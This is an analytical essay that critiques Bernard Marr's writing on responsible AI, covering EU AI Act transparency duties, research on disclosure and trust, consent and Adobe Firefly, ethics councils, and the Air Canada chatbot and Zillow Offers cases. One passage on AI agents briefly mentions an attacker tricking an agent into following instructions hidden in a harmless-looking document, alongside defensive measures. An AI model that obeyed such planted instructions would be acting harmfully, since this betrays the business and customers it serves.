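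Under Article 13, the supplier of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the company using it to interpret its output. This duty benefits the bank, not the applicant. Article 26 requires the bank to tell applicants that it uses such a system in decisions about them. Article 86 entitles anyone seriously harmed by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't explicitly require the bank to trace the model's internal workings. Article 50 covers chatbots and AI-generated content, whether or not the system is high-risk.

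The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. A company should therefore check the dates in the current text.

### Does openness build trust?

Marr's argument depends most on the claim that openness makes people trust AI. In *As AI Expands, Public Trust Seems To Be Falling*, trust covers both confidence in a system's answers and confidence that those who build and use AI will act ethically and in people's interests.

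The best-known evidence on disclosure goes against Marr. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, comparing people and firms that disclosed their use of AI with others that did not. In the university's account of the work, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Ober (2025) reports that disclosure lowered trust every time. Students had 16% less trust in a professor who used AI for grading, investors had 18% less trust in firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients had 20% less trust in graphic designers. It didn't help to add that a human had reviewed the output or that the AI had only done the proofreading.

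In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann examine the reasons. They had 94 people imagine working at a warehouse company and read a letter dismissing a colleague. Half of them saw that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their trust in the director averaged 2.38, compared with 2.81 in the other group, a difference of just under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). Those who saw the disclosure also thought the director was less committed and less authentic, and that the director's way of working was less typical. Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to shrink where AI use becomes routine.

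This experiment is fairly small, and it involves a dismissal letter, which is unkind to delegate to a chatbot. Most of the experiments also test something narrower than Marr's claim. They measure trust in a person who admits to using AI for work that others expected a human to do, which isn't quite the same as trust in a bank that explains its credit model. They also compare disclosing the use of AI with keeping it secret and not being found out. Ober reports that trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the use of AI, so a company that says nothing avoids the penalty only until someone finds out.

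Results from other studies are mixed. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) summarises several from the United States, the Netherlands and Britain, which found similar penalties for news but both positive and negative effects for advertising. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment with 40 news readers in which trust and subscriptions fell only when the disclosure was detailed. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a study of research abstracts in which readers trusted the text more if it carried a disclosure and speculated about its origin if it did not.

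Explanations do only slightly better than disclosures at building trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, which means that explainability is associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust. The results varied widely between studies, and most of the systems were not generative AI. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports an experiment in which adding explanations in the form of rules to an optimisation tool raised the average trust score from 56.4 to 59.9, roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation.

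People who trust a system more aren't always more willing to depend on it. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), students thought a transparent automatic grader was more accurate but were no more willing to let it grade them on a test.

Marr's claim that transparency is essential for trust is therefore too strong. Explanations seem to increase trust a little, and disclosure often reduces it, at least at first. Using trust as the goal is also a problem, because a bank could raise it with reassuring explanations that have nothing to do with how its model works, and customers would be worse off for believing them. A better argument for explainability than the one Marr usually gives is that a refused applicant needs a true reason, which they can dispute if the data is wrong, even if it makes them like the bank less.

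### Privacy and the limits of consent

Marr's main advice on privacy in *Responsible AI* (2024) is that companies should obtain clear, informed consent, protect the data they collect, and decide how much personalisation customers want. They should build all this into a system from the start, an approach known as privacy by design.

Marr points to security breaches at companies that held other people's sensitive data. An attack on PJ&A, a transcription service, exposed the healthcare records of nearly 14 million people, and hackers accessed the feeds of more than 150,000 cameras run by the security firm Verkada, some of them in clinics and prisons. The patients may well have agreed to have their records collected, but their consent didn't protect them. Marr says that defences must withstand today's most sophisticated attacks and anticipate future ones. This is a high standard, and he doesn't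 say how a firm would know it had met it.

His advice on personalisation is more practical. He warns that customers feel "creeped out" when a company seems to know too much, and suggests processing data on the customer's own phone or device so that it never leaves their possession. He admits this is harder to build, because a phone has much less computing power than a data centre. Processing data on the device suits a car that learns its driver's taste in music, but it would do little for the loan applicant, since the bank has to see the application to decide on it.

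In one example, Marr looks forward to insurance that fits his own needs and risks. This is in tension with his earlier fear that companies would use data to exclude people, because an insurer that prices each person's risk precisely will charge some people more than they can afford. On-device processing and good security wouldn't prevent this, and a customer who needs the insurance can hardly refuse consent.

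In the best part of the article, Marr asks when consent becomes invalid because its scope is so broad that a company could interpret it in ways the person never imagined, or because its terms are so complex that people will often misread them. He doesn't answer, but his wording suggests a usable test, which is whether the person could reasonably have foreseen the particular use of their data. Someone who lets a bank use their data "to improve our services" could probably foresee the bank checking their account for fraud. They would be less likely to foresee it training a model on their spending and selling that model to other lenders.

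### Adobe Firefly

Marr uses Firefly, Adobe's image generator, as his model case for both transparency and consent. In *Building Trust In AI*, he says Adobe published information on all the images it used for training, and assured users that it owned all the rights to them or that they were in the public domain. In the privacy article, he says Adobe trained its generative tools only on data whose creators "had explicitly given their consent". Neither article quotes Adobe's statements or the terms that the creators accepted.

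The two descriptions conflict. Copyright doesn't protect works in the public domain, often because it has expired, so anyone may use them without asking. A painter who died in 1890, for example, could not have consented to AI training. If Firefly's training data included such works, as the first article implies, the claim about explicit consent can't be true of all the data.

Holding the rights to a picture also doesn't prove that its creator consented to its use in training AI. A photographer might have given a picture library broad permission years before image generators existed, under a contract that didn't mention AI. The library might then be legally entitled to train on the picture, but the photographer would not have given informed and specific agreement. Marr raises this problem of over-broad consent a few lines before he mentions Adobe, but he doesn't apply it to the company.

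"Information on all of the images" is also ambiguous. It could mean a list of every picture, which artists could search for their own work, or a general description of where the pictures came from, which would not let them check. A business that wants to rely on a supplier's assurances should find out which it is getting. It should also ask what the contract said when creators uploaded their work, including whether it named AI training, and whether creators could refuse that use and still sell their pictures.

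By November 2025, Marr was discussing opt-outs and systems that let creators give or withdraw consent, which protect creators in quite different ways. An opt-out treats silence as agreement, so the pictures of a photographer who never saw the notice end up in the training data. If a photographer withdraws consent after training, the company can delete the picture from its collection, but it may have to retrain the model to remove what the model learned from it.

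## Why Marr says responsible AI pays, and how companies should govern it

Marr's advice costs money. A company has to pay for audits, reviewers and secure systems, and asking photographers for proper consent costs more than simply taking their pictures. Marr tells managers that they will get this money back. His reasoning, spread over several articles, has four steps:

1. People keep their data and custom away from AI that they distrust.
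2. They stop trusting it when they see biased decisions, secrecy or data breaches.
3. Companies can prevent these failures by building safeguards in from the start.
4. The trust that results is worth more than the safeguards cost.

Most of this is in Marr's *5 Dangerous Myths*, but his claim about profit has grown. In his early article on big data problems, he remarked that "ethical business practices are just good business", alongside his moral and legal reasons for openness. By September 2026, in *Why Responsible AI Could Be Your Biggest Competitive Advantage*, he had put the commercial reason first. He writes that avoiding disaster is now "only part of the opportunity", because a company that people trust can also innovate faster, attract staff and use AI in more valuable parts of its business. He doesn't repeat his moral argument for openness in that article.

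### The governance procedure

Marr gives his advice on AI governance in pieces. Suppose an airline wants a chatbot to answer questions about refunds. Put in order, his advice would look like this:

1. The airline teaches all its staff what AI is, how they can use it and what ethical problems it raises.
2. It sets up an ethics council, which evaluates every proposed use of AI. Marr says he often helps clients to do this.
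3. The council starts from the OECD's principles. AI should respect the law, human rights, democratic values and diversity, it should be secure and safe, and its developers should answer for how it works.
4. The project team looks for possible harm at every step while it is still planning the chatbot. Marr thinks that by launch it is too late, because the flaws are "baked in".
5. The airline writes a code of conduct for employees' own use of AI, so that nobody pastes customers' records into an unapproved tool.
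6. A named person answers for any harm the chatbot causes. Marr reports this as one of the "measures on the table" rather than as his own rule.
7. If the airline later replaces the chatbot with an AI agent, it limits what the agent can do without approval.

A company with no governance would be better off following this outline. But Marr doesn't say who should sit on the council, whether it can stop a project, or what it should do when a profitable project conflicts with a principle. The OECD's principles are too general to settle such cases. For example, a bank can't work out from the principle of respect for diversity what gap in error rates it may accept.

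His advice on agents is more specific. Marr (2026) explains in *5 AI Agent Mistakes That Could Cost Businesses Millions* that an agent can issue a refund, whereas a chatbot can answer a customer's question about one. An attacker might trick the agent into following instructions hidden in a harmless-looking document. Marr therefore wants companies to control what agents can reach, audit what they do, detect unusual behaviour automatically and apply "zero trust", the security principle of checking every request, even from inside the company. He also tells managers to listen to employees who fear for their jobs.

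However, he also asks for human oversight of "all agentic output", which conflicts with the main reason for using agents. If the airline's agent issues 2,000 refunds a day and an employee spends three minutes checking each one, that takes 100 hours a day, or about 13 full-time jobs. A more workable rule would let the agent pay small refunds, send large or unusual ones to a person, and have staff check a random sample of the rest. Marr mentioned such "autonomy thresholds" in 2025, but only as a topic for legislators, and he suggested no figures.

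### Fire wardens and police patrols

Marr's ethics council is also in tension with advice he published himself. When Marr interviewed Rumman Chowdhury, she objected to having "some governance group" judge every AI project in a company. She called this the "police patrol" model, and said it would stop projects and wouldn't create a good culture for ethical behaviour. She didn't want to leave the whole burden to data scientists either.

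Chowdhury would rather companies prepare for ethical problems the way offices prepare for fires. Someone raises the alarm, everyone meets at an agreed place outside, and nobody expects the office staff to put out the fire. She wants everyone in a company to know how to raise an ethical concern, with different roles for different people. For example, an airline employee who noticed that the chatbot was contradicting the refund policy would know whom to tell. Marr adds that nobody would bother calling a fire brigade that couldn't or wouldn't come, so somebody needs the power to act on the reports. He also thinks some regulation from above is necessary.

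A council and a system of wardens would catch different problems. Before a launch, a council can ask why a hiring tool is learning from ten years of mostly male résumés. Wardens can report what goes wrong months after the council has approved a system, but they will miss harms that show up only in statistics, such as a gap in error rates. A company could have both, and avoid Chowdhury's bottleneck by sending the council only the risky projects. IADS's *Responsible AI is becoming a growth strategy*, a department store association's summary of a management framework, recommends something similar, with a register of all the company's AI systems and a risk tier for each.

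### Do people avoid AI they distrust?

In *The Biggest Barriers Blocking Agentic AI Adoption* (2025), Marr calls trust "the biggie" among the obstacles to AI agents. People have to trust an agent with their personal data, and trust that the technology works and that it won't waste their money. This is surely right for some decisions, since few people would give their bank details to a shopping agent they expected to buy the wrong things.

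But people often keep using things they distrust. Marr blames Facebook's lack of transparency for much of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. Yet Facebook's monthly users increased over 2018, the year the scandal broke. Leaving would have meant losing touch with friends who stayed. Other people have no choice, such as job applicants who never learn that the employer uses AI.

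Marr has also cited a consumer survey commissioned by Truata, a company with a commercial interest in privacy. The survey recorded only what people said they would do, and someone can easily tell an interviewer they would leave a company over privacy and then stay. A better test would follow the same people to see whether they left. People can also trust a system without wanting to use it, as happened among the students who judged AI graders.

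Distrust probably costs a company most when its customers know that it uses AI and can easily go elsewhere. This describes shoppers using a store's chatbot much better than renters screened by a landlord's software.

### What Air Canada and Zillow lost

In the 2026 article, Marr gives three examples of AI harming a business: Amazon's recruiting tool, Air Canada's chatbot, and the house-buying business of Zillow, an American property website.

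Marr writes that Air Canada's chatbot "hallucinated", or made up, details of the refund policy. The facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told Moffatt that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused the claim. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

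Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that it is therefore unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. It could have been repeating an out-of-date script, so it is a guess to say that the chatbot "hallucinated".

The wrong answer was a product fault and hardly an ethical failure, but Air Canada's response is closer to Marr's subject. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay the difference. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers, and the tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission". If a named manager had been responsible for the chatbot, as in the procedure above, that person could have paid Moffatt and avoided the ruling. The direct loss was trivial for an airline, and Marr gives no estimate of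 lost bookings.

Zillow lost far more through Zillow Offers, a business that bought, renovated and resold houses. Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business, wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, warned of up to $265 million in further losses, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices.

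Marr blames the losses on "mistakes made by its AI". Investors who sued Zillow gave a more complicated account, which a judge summarised in a court order included in Zillow Group's (2026) appeal to the US Supreme Court. They alleged that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup" to catch up. By their account, purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter, but Zillow told investors that the growth came from better pricing models and strong demand. They also alleged that Zillow cut contractors' pay, so many turned down work and houses that it couldn't sell piled up.

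These are allegations, and the investors also quoted Zillow's admission that it couldn't predict prices accurately enough. But Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed the "manual overlays" until 9 November 2021, so it doesn't seem to dispute that they existed. The company agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*), but a settlement doesn't prove the allegations.

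Customers' distrust of AI didn't cause these losses. Many homeowners were happy to sell to Zillow because it was paying too much. In *Trust Is the Missing Ingredient in the AI Revolution*, Leibner (2026) divides trust into sincerity, reliability, competence and caring, and argues that it concerns "sufficiency, not morality". A restaurant, for example, earns trust by serving consistent food at the expected price. By this standard, Air Canada's chatbot was unreliable and Zillow's forecasts weren't competent enough. Only the allegation that Zillow misled investors concerns sincerity. Marr's two cases support testing products properly more than they support ethics, although Zillow's settlement suggests that a company can pay heavily for not being open about how it uses an algorithm.

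### Can an ethics council prevent failures?

In 2019, Google set up the industry's best-known ethics council, an external group of eight members, and dissolved it after eight days. Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, blame the council's design. Google planned only four meetings a year and didn't pay the members, and it was unclear which projects they would monitor or which executives would act on their advice. The article doesn't mention the immediate trigger, a protest by Google employees against the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

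Google's experience is a warning about setting up a council badly. Its council never worked as intended, so the case doesn't show whether one that did would prevent harm.

Candelon and colleagues answer many of the questions Marr leaves open. They want a senior executive, ideally the chief risk officer, to chair the council and sign off on every AI project. The council should be able to veto projects, include outsiders, and publish its recommendations along with whether the company followed them. They claim that a stronger council is less likely to slow projects down, but they give no evidence, and Chowdhury expected a group that judged everything to be more likely to do so. Two of the three work for BCG, a consultancy whose clients have included some of the companies they discuss.

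Zillow also shows a limit to Marr's advice about the planning stage. If the investors are right, managers changed how the company used the algorithm after it was in operation. A council that had approved the original system would have needed to review it again when people started adding 7% to its offers. Candelon and colleagues recommend periodic reviews for this reason. Marr's version of the OECD principles also includes continuous risk assessment, which deserves more emphasis than he gives it.

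### Does the trust earn more than it costs?

Much of the support for this claim comes from companies that sell AI or advice about it. IBM, which sells AI to businesses, makes nearly the same case as Marr in *Responsible AI is a competitive advantage*. Finextra's *Responsible AI: The next strategic advantage for UK businesses*, a company's post from late 2025, reports that 87% of the British business leaders it surveyed thought transparent and accountable AI practices would be critical within a few years. This is a forecast by managers and doesn't measure what such practices have earned. According to RIMPA's *Corporate Digital Responsibility* (2026), the researchers Michael Wade and Jochen Wirtz also see responsibility as a strategic capability, but that is a judgement about strategy rather than a measured return.

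To measure the return on good governance, a researcher would have to compare similar companies with and without it over several years. Even then, a link between governance and profit could arise because profitable companies can more easily afford ethics councils. The research firm Forrester reports that only 42% of AI decision-makers say their organisation's official AI strategy includes governance. This could mean that the others are missing an opportunity, as Marr might argue, or that they have looked for the profit and not found it.

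Marr's examples of success describe what companies do and how they present themselves. He praises social media companies for labelling deepfakes and protecting private messages, then concedes that much of this came from "pressure and legislation". The companies would have needed less pressure if these measures had been obviously profitable.

Marr describes the safety stance of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, as a business decision meant to attract corporate customers who can't risk looking irresponsible. He doesn't quote the company or name a contract it won this way. Such contracts would be some evidence for his reading, but they wouldn't show what the company would do if keeping a safety rule meant losing a large customer. A stance adopted purely for business reasons should give way once it drives away more customers than it attracts. Marr's other example is Apple, which promoted its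 AI as private because much of the processing happens on the user's device. On-device processing is a real difference between products, but he gives no evidence that it increased phone sales.

A competitive advantage also has to be something that customers can see and competitors lack. Most bank customers can't inspect a credit model, and any bank can call itself responsible on its website. Checks that the law requires of every bank may still be worthwhile, but they don't set one bank apart. Marr noted in 2025 that companies may limit transparency to protect secrets that give them an advantage, and in those cases openness could lose them business.

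### When the harm is profitable

Marr's argument has most trouble with a harm that makes money and that customers are unlikely to notice. Suppose an insurer's model learns which customers never compare prices, and charges them more. This brings in an extra £3 million. The insurer thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone will find out, and that exposure would cost it £40 million in lost business. If *G* is the gain, *q* the chance of exposure and *L* the loss, the practice is profitable on average when

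$$G > qL$$

Here *qL* is £2 million, so a manager who cared only about money would continue the practice, and would have a reason to hide it better because that lowers *q*. Marr writes that people lose trust if they "see" AI making biased decisions, but these customers don't see it. IADS likewise accepts in its summary that manipulation may bring short-term gains but reduce trust, yet the company loses that trust only if somebody finds out.

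Candelon and colleagues describe a real company that gave up money in a similar position. A drugstore chain used AI to rank American neighbourhoods by how much profit or loss its stores there would make. Its managers realised that the system would consistently recommend closing stores in neighbourhoods with large minority and low-income populations. They intervened to keep those stores open at a loss because they didn't want to reduce poorer people's access to medicines. Candelon and colleagues attribute the decision to the chain's values, though it may also have gained some goodwill.

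A company can also earn trust by appearing ethical, which is easier than behaving well. Critics use the term ethics washing for companies that adopt the language and committees of ethics without changing what they do. An ethics council with no veto would let a company do this. In *Why 'AI Ethics' Is a Misnomer*, Walther (2026) writes that the phrase "AI ethics" now appears in boardrooms, procurement checklists and investors' presentations as a signal of seriousness, and worries that such language misplaces accountability. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects trust as the goal, arguing in *AI & Global Governance* that no one should trust AI and that engineers can and should build it for accountability instead. The insurer's customers would then need someone who could inspect its prices and hold the company accountable for them, whether or not they trusted it.

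Marr himself published a more uncomfortable version of this criticism in a podcast episode with Ari Waldman, who wrote *Industry Unbound*, a book about how technology companies handle privacy. An endorsement printed in the book describes "privacy professionals" who gradually accommodate themselves to surveillance. According to the summary of the episode, which has the same name as the book, recent changes in privacy law are exactly what corporations want, and even people who think of themselves as privacy advocates often take part in corporate wrongdoing without knowing it.

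This can happen even when everyone is sincere. A privacy team might write clear notices, collect everyone's consent and document each decision, and that work could make it easier for the company to gather more data. Marr recommends the same kinds of tools, including consent, internal policies and reviewers employed by the company. Waldman's point about the law also makes it risky to assume that regulators will deal with what companies miss.

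Marr's writing contains a good reply to some of this. He told companies early on that openness about data was "the right thing to do", so he doesn't have to defend the insurer. He also expects the law to play a part. In November 2025 he predicted that legislators would discuss penalties for organisations that let machines act irresponsibly. If regular inspections raised the insurer's chance of exposure from 5% to 10%, the expected loss would be £4 million, and the practice would no longer be profitable.

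He also gives managers an argument they can use to get funding. Someone who wants £50,000 to test a chatbot has to persuade a finance director, who may care little about ethics but will understand an embarrassing ruling. Many failures come from carelessness and gain the company almost nothing. Air Canada, for example, did not plan to profit from a wrong answer about bereavement fares. In cases like that, a selfish manager and a principled one would both pay for the test, and the financial argument may be more likely to get it approved.

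If a manager has justified every previous safeguard by its return, they will find it hard to defend a later one that the finance director shows will never pay for itself. Marr's older reason, that it is the right thing to do, would still apply.
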